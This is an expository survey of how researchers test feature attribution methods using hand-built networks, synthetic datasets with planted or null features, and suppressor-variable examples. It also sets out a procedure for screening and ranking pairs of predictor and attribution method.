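The weights of a linear predictor are easy to read, but a test of attribution methods for images needs a model closer to an image classifier. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set every weight of a convolutional network by hand. The network takes an image of coloured patches on a nearly black background and classifies it by the colour that covers the most pixels.

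Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a few ReLUs are enough to recognise one particular value. For a whole number *x*, the function

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. Therefore ReLU(*I*<sub>>126</sub>(*x*) − *I*<sub>>127</sub>(*x*)) is 1 only for *x* = 127. The network adds the results of three such detectors, one for each colour channel, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, which leaves 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matches. Every pixel in a coloured patch thus matters equally, and background pixels do not matter at all.

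Zhang and colleagues scored each map by its F₁, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the map's total score falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area it covers), and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the background colour as its baseline, which forces the score of every background pixel to 0. LIME's result depended on the software that divided the image into patches. It failed with one program, passed at 0.5 but not at 0.6 with another, and passed at both marks with a third. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for deep networks, found the relevant pixels but often mixed up evidence for and against a colour, so it passed only when the signs were ignored. Grad-CAM passed for positive evidence when its maps were compared with a blurred version of the right answer, to allow for their coarseness.

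The result for Integrated Gradients depends partly on how relevance is defined. The test counts a pixel as relevant if it differs from the background, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline compares the image with a black one. The network is also unusual because each detector responds only to one exact colour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully resemble a trained network, and they use it only to find counterexamples. A method that fails the test does not work for every network of this type, but passing is weak evidence that it works for other networks.

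In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a set of small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour, much as a programmer tests one function at a time. In the "conflict" network, one feature cancels the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The table shows the mean squared error of each method, where 0 means a perfect map. Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP does so by fitting a linear model.

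| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |

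Gradient methods do poorly when features conflict because the cancelling feature pushes hidden units to zero, where a ReLU passes no gradient back. In networks trained on the same task, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had an error of only about 0.06. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many units, so some gradient still passes back. A method can therefore look worse on a hand-built network than on a trained one.

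Even when every weight is known, there are several ways to divide credit between features that interact. Suppose a switch *s* changes the weight of income from 1 to 3, so that *f* = (1 + 2*s*) × income. With the switch on and an income of 10, the output is 30. Multiplying income by its active weight credits all 30 to income. The Shapley value with a zero baseline gives income 20 and the switch 10. Deleting one feature at a time gives 30 for income and 20 for the switch. Lee and colleagues derive their right answers by setting features to a reference value, usually zero. The errors of Shapley sampling on the last three tasks may only reflect a different rule for dividing credit.

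A method can also fail a test because of a fault in the software. In another of these tests, some features add the same amount to the score of every class and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should have had an error of 0 but scored 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. After they corrected this, the error fell to 0.

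### Data that leave one way to solve the task

Most researchers want to test methods on trained networks, so they design the data and let the network learn from it. But the network may solve the task in a way the designer did not intend. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images while ignoring the centre. A faithful map of this network would leave the centre blank and receive a lower score as a result.

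Some recent benchmarks still assume that an accurate network follows the designer's rule. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy picture-book backgrounds and considers it reasonable to assume that the network relies on the shapes. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that plants patterns in time series, is based on the similar argument that an accurate predictor "likely" relies on those patterns. In the shapes benchmark, the backgrounds carry no information about the class, so a map that marks them is probably wrong. A map that leaves out part of a shape is harder to fault, because a network can tell a square from a circle by its corners.

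In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) checked whether networks had learned the intended rule. They generated abstract pictures of lung nodules with six adjustable attributes and computed a diagnostic score from 1 to 5 for each. In nodules without internal structure, an oval shape adds two points and a round one subtracts two; in nodules with internal structure, these effects are reversed. With 1,800 training images, four of the five networks placed more than 99% of test nodules within one point of the correct score. But when Gallée and colleagues varied roundness alone, the networks followed the rule only for nodules without internal structure.

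The networks had only partly learned the rule despite their high accuracy, so a test on them could have wrongly counted against an attribution method. The data set comes with a mask of the relevant region for each attribute. Gallée and colleagues compared these masks with one network's attention maps and found that the maps followed the general outline of the nodule more than the specific regions. They made this comparison by eye and did not rank attribution methods.

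Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds*, measure what the network uses instead of inferring it from the rule. They rendered 50,000 training and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To measure how much a part matters, they remove it and record the drop in the class score. The training images include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species they could still belong to, so the test avoids the unfamiliar inputs that weaken ordinary deletion tests. However, removing one part at a time still misses redundant parts.

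Another of their measures shows how easily a right answer meant to describe the network can end up describing the data instead. It compares the marked parts with every set of parts that would suffice to identify the species, and keeps the best match. If the tail alone and the wings alone would each suffice, a map that marks the tail gets a perfect score even when the network uses only the wings.

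Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Among the methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. LIME found the relevant parts about as well but scored their relative importance poorly. Every method was weak at ranking the parts. BagNet scored highest overall. It classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, which makes its decisions easier to express as a map.

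### Features the predictor must use

A network may not use an added clue, even one that matches the label perfectly. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier data set in which the background always revealed whether the picture showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on it was accurate with either the background or the animal alone, so nobody could know which one a correct map should mark.

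Their solution is to spoil the other evidence:

1. Keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. With two classes, a network that sees only the original image can now expect an accuracy of at most *p*\* = max(*r*, 1 − *r*).
2. Alter the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every image in the positive class.
3. Train a network and confirm that its accuracy on new images is well above *p*\*.
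4. Measure how much of the total absolute score falls on the altered region.

A network that ignored the watermark could still exceed *p*\* by luck. On *N* test images, the probability that it reaches accuracy *p* is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

With *r* = 0.5, the chance of getting 190 of 200 images right is below 10⁻⁴³.

The altered region has to include every place where the absence of a clue could be informative. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have it at the bottom, a network may recognise negative images by the empty top edge. A correct map would then mark the top edge, even though it has no watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore include both edges in the altered region for every image.

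Researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species with random labels and one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, pixel noise or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, which required relying on the alteration, so nearly all of the attribution score should have fallen on the altered region. Of the five methods tested (SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME), SHAP did best. On average, it placed 69% of the score on regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often did better when the clue was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one.

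Zhou and colleagues also varied how well the original image could predict the label. When *r* = 0.8, the original features alone allow at most 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and about 100% with the watermark. Averaged over both orders of adding the two sources, the watermark contributes at least ½(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35 to accuracy and the original features at most ½(0.3 + 0) = 0.15, so the watermark should receive at least 70% of the attribution. SHAP's scores for the watermark fell as *r* rose, as expected, but there was no such pattern for the other alterations.

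One test on beer reviews changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. The network reached more than 97% accuracy. Its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the summary of the review, gave the articles 8.6% of the total weight, though they made up 7.9% of the words. The network reads the whole sentence in both directions before it assigns the weights, so its representation of a neighbouring word may already contain the information about the article. The result may therefore not be the almost complete failure it appears to be.

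Lee and colleagues trained versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed one-token answer whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that did this most reliably, deleting words one at a time placed all of the attribution on the trigger. Shapley sampling placed 67% there, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. In a less reliable version, the methods ranked in the same order, but none placed more than 8% on the trigger. The perfect result for deletion is unsurprising when a single word decides the answer, and the lower percentages in the less reliable version may be due more to the model than to the methods.

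### Features that cannot matter

A null feature is one that the predictor provably does not use for the target class. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, create such features for an ordinary ImageNet network without retraining it. They start from an image of random noise, *X*, and optimise two patches. Patch *A* raises the score of class *a*. Patch *N* raises the score of a different class but should leave the score of *a* unchanged, with or without the other patch:

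$$f_a(X_{A,N}) = f_a(X_A), \qquad f_a(X_N) = f_a(X).$$

A correct map for class *a* should then assign no attribution to patch *N*. Across 1,000 such images, Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, scored best, at 0.047, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.135. Integrated Gradients scored 0.534, Guided Backpropagation 0.704, the gradient 0.835 and DeepSHAP 1.03. Khakzar and colleagues describe the score as the null patch's share of the total attribution, but DeepSHAP's score above 1 is hard to interpret as a share, so the scores are safer to use as a ranking than as percentages.

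Before blaming a method, the researcher has to confirm that both equations hold closely, because the optimisation only makes the differences small. Even exact equality applies only to the patch as a whole, not to its individual pixels. Suppose two pixels in the patch contribute *p*₁ − *p*₂ to the output and both have the value 1. Removing the patch doesn't change the output, but changing either pixel alone does, so the gradient (1, −1) is correct. This gradient passes the test if its values are summed with their signs, which gives 0, but fails if their absolute values are summed, which gives 2.

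A second experiment shows why this test should not be used alone. Khakzar and colleagues generated two patches that were each sufficient for the same class score, then measured the correlation between the two patches' attributions from each method. Extremal Perturbation, which did best on the null test, had the lowest correlation, −0.68, because it tends to mark one patch and omit the other. Guided Backpropagation had the highest, 0.70, but it also marks patches that do not matter.

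### From synthetic to natural data

A developer choosing a method needs to know whether the ranking from such a benchmark holds for real data. Rankings already differ between benchmarks. SHAP was the best method for planted features and DeepSHAP the worst for null features, though the two use different approximations. Within FunnyBirds, the order of gradient times input and RISE changed from one network to another. Hesse and colleagues write that their findings appear to carry over to real data, mainly because several of these findings agree with earlier studies. But at least one finding, that taking absolute values made Integrated Gradients slightly worse, contradicts earlier results for pixels.

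*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares methods more directly on tabular data. The method in the title is gradient times input with a filter that keeps only the directions in which the gradient varies most over the training data. Katakam compared it with four others on three synthetic tasks, each with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. Katakam then used each method's feature rankings in a remove-and-retrain test on two real data sets, one on income and one on credit card defaults. The synthetic columns show the rank correlation with the right answer (higher is better), and the real-data columns show the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better).

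| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

AGOP-IxG ranks first on all three synthetic tasks but last on the income data and third on the credit data. The methods' order on the linear task has a rank correlation of −0.8 with their order on the income data and 0.7 with their order on the credit data. The methods differ very little on the real data, and Katakam notes that remove-and-retrain tests an average ranking of features, whereas the synthetic tasks test individual maps. Even so, these results give a developer no reason to assume that the best method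 on synthetic tasks will also be best on real data.

A deeper problem with the synthetic scores is that Katakam's right answer is essentially gradient times input computed on the function that generated the data, rather than on the trained network. Applied to the trained network, the same formula comes last on the linear task and places 30% of its total on noise features, probably because the network itself reacts to them. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted every training example, including those mislabelled by chance, which probably required some use of noise. AGOP-IxG may score well because its filter hides the networks' use of noise.

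The data also don't determine the right answer. The label is the class with the highest score, so adding 1 to a feature's weight for all three classes changes the "correct" attribution without changing any label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the general criticism that many benchmarks for tabular data define the right answer independently of the predictor.

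### Suppressor variables

Some researchers deliberately define the right answer in terms of the data, mainly because a feature can help a predictor without being related to the label.

Suppose the label *z* is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a disturbance *d* is −2, 0 or 2, independently of *z*. The predictor receives *x*₁ = *z* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*. From *x*₁ alone, the best guess is right two-thirds of the time, because the values 1 and −1 fit both labels. From *x*₂ alone, it is right half of the time, which is no better than chance. The best predictor is

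$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z,$$

which is always right. It gives *x*₂ a weight of −1, although *x*₂ by itself contains no information about *z*. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it removes a disturbance from another feature.

Common methods mark *x*₂ as important. If *z* = −1 and *d* = 2, the input is (1, 2) and the gradient is (1, −1). Gradient times input gives (1, −2), and so do Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features gives each feature −½, because *x*₁ = 1 does not determine the label and only the two values together do. Deletion also marks *x*₂ as important, because setting it to 0 changes the output from −1 to 1.

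In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that such maps mislead the people who use them. They propose the statistical association property, which allows a method to mark a feature as important only if that feature is statistically associated with the target. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good predictor uses age to correct for this. A doctor who sees age marked as important may conclude that it is a risk factor, or reject the predictor because it seems to rely on something irrelevant.

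Audits for discrimination face the same problem. If *x*₁ is a test score that depends partly on the applicant's sex, *x*₂, a predictor may use *x*₂ to remove the bias. Its output is then independent of sex, but the map marks sex as important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders. Confounders are associated with the target and can make a predictor fail when that association disappears in new data.

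One can reply that the map describes the predictor correctly. If the sensor for *x*₂ breaks and always reports 0, the predictor's answer is wrong a third of the time, and an engineer looking for the cause needs a map that includes *x*₂. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a predictor uses. They object that finding these features does not explain how or why the predictor uses them, and that "using a feature" is ambiguous. The output changes if only the recorded value of *x*₂ changes, but it stays the same if the disturbance itself changes, because *x*₁ and *x*₂ then change together.

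No method can satisfy both the statistical association property and the requirement set by Sundararajan and colleagues. They require a feature to have a nonzero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and receive different predictions. The input (1, 2) and the baseline (1, 0) differ only in *x*₂, and their outputs are −1 and 1, so *x*₂ must receive a nonzero score, which the statistical association property rules out. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) presents both definitions of importance, one based on a feature's influence on the predictor's decision and the other on its statistical relation to the target, and argues that the statistical relation should be a precondition for importance.

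That precondition is too strict for some of its intended purposes. Suppose two gene variants each occur in half of the population, independently of each other, and a disease occurs when exactly one of them is present. Together the variants completely determine the disease, but neither alone is associated with it, so marking either would violate the property. Haufe and colleagues name discovering unknown genetic interactions as one of the things people hope to do with explanation methods.

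The Pattern method, which they recommend for linear predictors, scores each feature by how it varies with the predictor's output. In the example with the disturbance, it gives (1, 0), correctly leaving out the suppressor. But for the lender who uses *x*₁ and ignores its copy *x*₂, it gives both columns the same score. This satisfies the statistical association property, since both columns are related to the target, but wrongly suggests that the lender uses *x*₂.

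In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026) apply the statistical definition to language. They wrote 1,610 sentences in male, female and non-binary versions that differ only in words such as "she" and "he", and trained variants of BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the altered words are associated with the label, so a correct map should mark nothing else. Integrated Gradients, LIME and Gradient SHAP did best on BERT, but none of them matched a variant of Pattern computed from the data alone. Wilming and colleagues suggest this could be because the methods mark suppressors, or because BERT really does use other words, having learned gender stereotypes in its earlier training. If BERT does use other words, the benchmark penalises maps that are faithful to the model. The Pattern variant doesn't use the model at all, so it would give the same scores even if every weight were randomised.

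## Ranking and screening pairs of predictor and attribution method

A developer who has trained two networks and is considering five attribution methods has ten pairs to choose from. Benchmarks with known correct answers can rank the methods on other people's networks, but those rankings may not hold for the developer's own. The developer can instead screen the ten pairs by discarding those that fail a basic check and ranking the rest on graded measures such as deletion. Co-12 lists properties but no thresholds for passing, so the developer has to set them.

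### Why the pair is the unit

The same method can do well on one predictor and badly on another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the weight-randomisation test on three object detectors, networks that locate and name objects in a photograph. They combined each detector with Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, and judged the maps of these 12 pairs by eye on six criteria. For instance, a pair lost a point if its maps for the randomised detector looked like the output of an edge detector. With EfficientDet-D0, all four methods got the top score of 7, and with SSD512, all four got 5. With Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients got 5, but both versions of Guided Backpropagation got 1.

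EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient there. The randomised Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which kept the SSIM high. Judging Guided Backpropagation without specifying the network would average over two quite different procedures.

Some attribution methods cannot be separated from their predictor. B-cos networks produce their own attribution maps only because their developers train them with special units. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* benchmarks them alongside methods that work on ordinary networks, so the benchmark partly compares predictors.

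A score can also reflect the predictor more than the method. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss and with two contrastive losses, which pull images of the same class together in the network's internal representation and push other images apart. They scored two attribution methods on five Co-12 properties. In the deletion test on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM's area under the curve was 0.37 with cross-entropy and 0.27 with one of the contrastive losses. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.17 and 0.10. A lower area is better, so contrastive training seemed to make the maps more faithful. But Arrighi and colleagues concede that the maps of the cross-entropy networks are not necessarily worse. Contrastively trained networks may be more robust to damaged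 images, which would make the deletion test more reliable on them.

Subtracting the result for a random deletion order removes some of this effect. For example, a method might have an area of 0.30 on one predictor, where a random order gives 0.35, and 0.40 on another, where a random order gives 0.60. The first pair has the lower, and therefore better, raw area, but it beats random deletion by only 0.05, while the second pair beats it by 0.20.

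Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, found a similar effect for uncertainty attributions, which score features by how much they contribute to the uncertainty of a prediction. They estimated uncertainty by switching off parts of a network at random and measuring how much its predictions varied. On a wine quality data set, five attribution methods had deletion areas between 1.115 and 1.219 when the researchers switched off units, and between 0.891 and 0.947 when they switched off connections. Changing from units to connections changed each method's score by at least twice as much as changing the attribution method did.

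### From properties to gates

A screening procedure can have six steps:

1. State the question that the maps have to answer, and choose the properties this requires.
2. Choose a test for each property, and note which tests overlap.
3. Set a gate, or pass mark, for each sanity check before looking at the results.
4. Discard every pair that fails a gate.
5. Rank the remaining pairs on each graded measure and combine the ranks.
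6. Report how much the ranks vary between measures, inputs and training runs.

Pass/fail gates come before ranking because, in an average, a good score on one property can make up for a complete failure on another. The developer should set the gates in advance. Padmanabhan and colleagues had no fixed pass mark in their study of object detectors. They write in their results that all the methods pass weight randomisation, because every map changed, but in their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passes.

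A natural way to screen pairs is to require each one to score better than a dummy, a map that explains nothing. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine real methods with three dummies: a random map, an edge detector, and a smooth blob always in the centre of the image. The table shows why one dummy is not enough.

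| Test | Dummies that should do badly | Dummy that does well without explaining anything |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | All three | None, in principle |
| Weight randomisation | Edge detector, blob | Random map, because it changes every time |
| Comparing maps for two classes | Edge detector, blob | Random map, for the same reason |
| Stability under small input changes | Random map, edge detector | Blob, because it never changes |
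| Size of the map | Blob | Not clear for the other two |

Beating the random map in the stability test is a very small achievement for a pair, and even a perfect method cannot beat the blob in that test. A random map would pass the weight test, but running the method twice on the same input detects it.

In practice, the deletion tests often failed to distinguish the dummies from real methods. Stassin and colleagues applied six faithfulness tests to two ImageNet networks and one CIFAR-10 network, with 2,000 images from each data set. None of the six consistently ranked all three dummies poorly. Two deletion tests ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, possibly because scattered black pixels disrupt a network more than a compact hole does. If a dummy beats real methods, the developer should first suspect the test, and try another replacement value or another test before discarding anything.

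A pair can also beat a dummy by luck. Let *d*ᵢ be the amount by which it beats the dummy on input *i*. With the average *d̄*, the standard deviation *s* and *n* inputs, one possible gate is

$$\bar d - 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} > 0 .$$

If the average advantage is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the pair just passes with 100 inputs and fails with 50. With 10,000 inputs, an advantage of 0.004 would be enough to pass, but that is too small to notice in use, so the gate also needs a minimum advantage. Of 400 pairs that are no better than the dummy, about ten would pass by chance.

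Screening also needs a rule for missing results. Eigen-CAM, one of the two methods in the study of contrastive training, produces the same map for every class, and Arrighi and colleagues left its contrastivity entry blank. For a user who needs to know why the network preferred one class to another, this blank counts as a failure, and a contrastivity gate would have removed all six Eigen-CAM pairs from the comparison.

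The order of the tests affects how much computing time screening takes. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, separate tests that need only a finished map from tests that must run the attribution method again. Deletion needs only the finished map, while stability needs a new map for every altered input. For one slow method, Stassin and colleagues spent about 22 hours on a stability test that used only ten altered copies of each image, with five jobs running in parallel. It makes sense to run the fast tests first and the slow ones only on the pairs that pass.

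### An invented example

Suppose a clinic wants maps that show why a network diagnosed one lung disease rather than another. It has two networks and two attribution methods, M and N (all numbers here are invented). The clinic randomises each network's output layer and discards any pair of network and method whose maps before and after randomisation have a signed rank correlation above 0.5. It then scores the remaining pairs on three graded measures: the advantage over random deletion, the share of diagnoses that stay the same when only the top tenth of the pixels is kept, and the largest change in the map under slight noise.

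| Pair | Correlation after randomisation | Deletion advantage (higher is better) | Diagnoses preserved (higher is better) | Change under noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: network 1, method M | 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| B: network 1, method N | 0.20 | 0.18 | 70% | 0.40 |
| C: network 2, method M | 0.15 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.20 |
| D: network 2, method N | 0.97 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.30 |

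D has the best deletion score but fails weight randomisation, so the clinic discards it. Method N fails only on network 2, so discarding D does not rule out B. The other three pairs rank as follows:

| Pair | Deletion | Preservation | Noise | Mean rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 3 |

A has the best mean rank, but B wins if the clinic chooses the pair whose worst rank is best. The mean suits a clinic that can accept unstable maps in exchange for better deletion results, while the worst rank suits one that cannot accept a serious weakness in any of the three.

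A's lead also depends on counting two similar tests separately. Deletion and preservation both measure how far the marked pixels account for the diagnosis. If the clinic averages the ranks from these two tests first, then averages the result with the rank for noise, all three pairs have an average rank of 2. The ranks also don't show how large the differences are. In the deletion test, A beats B by 0.02 and C by 0.10, and a difference of 0.02 might disappear with another set of images.

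Another weakness of mean ranks is that they depend on which pairs are included. With D included, the mean ranks would be 2.33 for A, 3 for B, 3 for C and 1.67 for D, so B and C would tie. Removing D puts B ahead of C, even though their scores stay the same. A clinic that discards pairs after ranking them should therefore recompute the ranks.

### Was it right to discard D?

If D had been included, it would have won by both mean rank and worst rank, so the gate decides the outcome. D can fail the gate and still have a good deletion score because a method that marks whatever the early layers respond to will often mark the lungs or the lesion, and removing those pixels lowers the score for almost any diagnosis. But the clinic asked why the network chose one disease over another, and a map that hardly changes when the output weights are randomized cannot be used to explain that choice, even if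 it helps find the region the network looks at.

The clinic still has reason to check D again before discarding it, because the score in the weight test depends partly on the images and the task. It can compare D's maps for two diseases in the same scan, ideally in scans where the evidence for each disease lies in a different place. If those maps are also nearly identical, D has shown the same fault in two different tests and the clinic should discard it. If they differ as expected, the correlation of 0.97 is probably misleading, and D should go back into the ranking. A clinic that only wanted to know which parts of the scan affect the network at all could also keep D, provided it told the doctors that the maps do not explain the choice of disease.

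The gate's limit is somewhat arbitrary, because the theory of the test does not distinguish a correlation of 0.49 from one of 0.51. D is so far from the limit that any reasonable gate would reject it. For a pair near the limit, the clinic should repeat the randomisation with several seeds and report whether moving the limit changes the winner.

### What published comparisons have done

The main published comparisons rank pairs or attribution methods, but none discards a pair before ranking. In the table, networks trained on different data sets or in different ways count as separate predictors, while repeated runs of the same training count as one predictor.

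| Subject | Pairs | Measures | Reference for a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, scans and point clouds (LATEC) | 378 | 20 | None |
| Images (Meta-Rank) | 104 | Deletion in two orders | None |
| Object detectors | 12 | Six visual criteria and SSIM | None |
| Contrastively trained classifiers | 12 | Up to seven | None |
| Time-series classifiers | 117 | Deletion and three others | Random deletion |
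| Uncertainty attributions | 18 | Eight | Two methods expected to fail |

The largest benchmark is LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues present in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 methods, nine data sets and nine network architectures. Some methods work only on some architectures, which leaves 378 pairs. Applying 20 measures to each pair gives the 7,560 combinations that Klein and colleagues report. Eleven measures concern faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity, meaning how concise the map is.

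In LATEC, Klein and colleagues first take the median score over the inputs for each pair and measure. They average these medians over data sets and architectures, then rank the methods separately on each measure. They report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. Ranking the measures separately avoids adding up scores on incompatible scales, and the standard deviation shows when a method with a mediocre mean rank did very well on some measures and very badly on others.

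Researchers who used only one faithfulness measure could have called Guided Backpropagation the best method or the worst, depending on which one they chose. On ordinary images, its mean rank for faithfulness was 7.6 out of 17, but it ranked first on two measures, second on a deletion test that removes single pixels, and last on ROAD.

Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data. It ranked consistently well for faithfulness and robustness, but on images it came last on all three complexity measures. Klein and colleagues state that LATEC compares methods and does not establish whether any of them is faithful in general, so ranking first does not amount to passing a screening test.

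Meta-Rank, a benchmark by Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, is narrower. They applied eight attribution methods to 13 image classifiers and deleted pixels in two orders, highest scores first and lowest scores first. This gave 26 test cases, each with its own ranking. If *P* is the share of cases in which method *p* ranks above method *q*, Meta-Rank looks for scores κ that satisfy

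$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

for every two methods. A method that beats another in 20 of 26 cases, for example, should score log(20/6) ≈ 1.20 more. Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight unknown scores, so the scores can usually satisfy them only approximately. If one method wins every case, the right-hand side is infinite and the formula needs a correction.

Gradient times input scored highest at 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.07. Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation, scored lowest at −3.97. The eight published scores add up to zero apart from rounding, so a positive score means only that a method did better than the average of the eight methods. Adding a few very poor methods would raise the scores of all the others.

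*EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026), a study of time-series classifiers, comes closest to setting a threshold that pairs must pass. It scored nine classifiers with up to five attribution methods each, on measurements from welding, machine tools and heartbeats. It subtracted each pair's deletion result from the result of random deletion, so a useful map should score above zero. The best pair differed across the data sets. Saliency maps on one classifier led on the machine-tool data with 0.08, Integrated Gradients on another led on the heartbeats with 0.21, and RISE on a third led on the welding data with 0.25. The pair that led on the welding data scored −0.01 on the machine-tool data.

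Hahn and colleagues report scores for all the pairs, including those a gate would have excluded. To two decimal places, 24 of the 39 pairs on the machine-tool data scored no better than random deletion, compared with one on the heartbeat data and three on the welding data.

For some of them, the predictor is more likely to be at fault. In the machine-tool data, 96% of the examples belong to one class. A classifier that always predicted this class would have an average F₁ of about 0.49 over the two classes. Two of the nine classifiers scored exactly 0.49 under random deletion, and no method did noticeably better than random deletion on either of them. If these classifiers gave nearly the same answer whatever the researchers deleted, the test could not show whether a method was better than random deletion. Screening should therefore begin by checking that the predictor works and that its output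 responds to deletion. Otherwise, methods will be discarded because of the predictor's faults.

Schiller and colleagues deliberately included two methods that should fail, LIME and sampled SHAP. Their way of attributing uncertainty requires a deterministic attribution method, and these two are random. When they repeated the calculation on the wine data, the rank correlation between the results was 0.005 to 0.128 for these two and above 0.96 for the three others. A gate at 0.5 would have removed both. But the two methods did only slightly worse than the others on the deletion test, and SHAP had the best continuity result. The choice of similarity measure is critical here too, because SHAP's repeated maps agreed at about 0.96 by cosine similarity and would have passed a gate based on it.

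### Do the rankings hold?

A ranking is useful to a developer only if it holds for new images, and preferably also for new data sets and networks. The evidence on data sets and networks is divided. Klein and colleagues found that rankings typically carry over between data sets and architectures when the kind of data stays the same, with the Grad-CAM family and LRP as the main exceptions. Rankings changed considerably between kinds of data. LIME's mean rank for faithfulness was 14.7 out of 17 on ordinary images, but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, the best of any method tested on them.

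Duan and colleagues found much less agreement. They called two rankings strongly correlated if Spearman's ρ was above 0.8. This was true of only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks on the same data set, and 5 of 18 between data sets with the same network. Guided Backpropagation did very well on a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet but was third from last on one trained on photographs of food. None of the nine comparisons between the two deletion orders showed a strong correlation. Switching to ROAD did not help in the four cases they tried.

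Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. LATEC averages over many measures and inputs before comparing, which removes noise, and it includes methods that do badly nearly everywhere on images, which makes rankings look alike. Meta-Rank uses one kind of test, and several of its eight methods are closely related, so small differences in score can reorder them. A developer choosing among three or four good candidates faces a situation more like Meta-Rank's. Gevaert and colleagues, who used eight data sets, also found that results on one do not necessarily hold on another, and they recommend running a benchmark for each use case. In some of their benchmarks, DeepSHAP was no better than DeepLIFT, which takes less computation.

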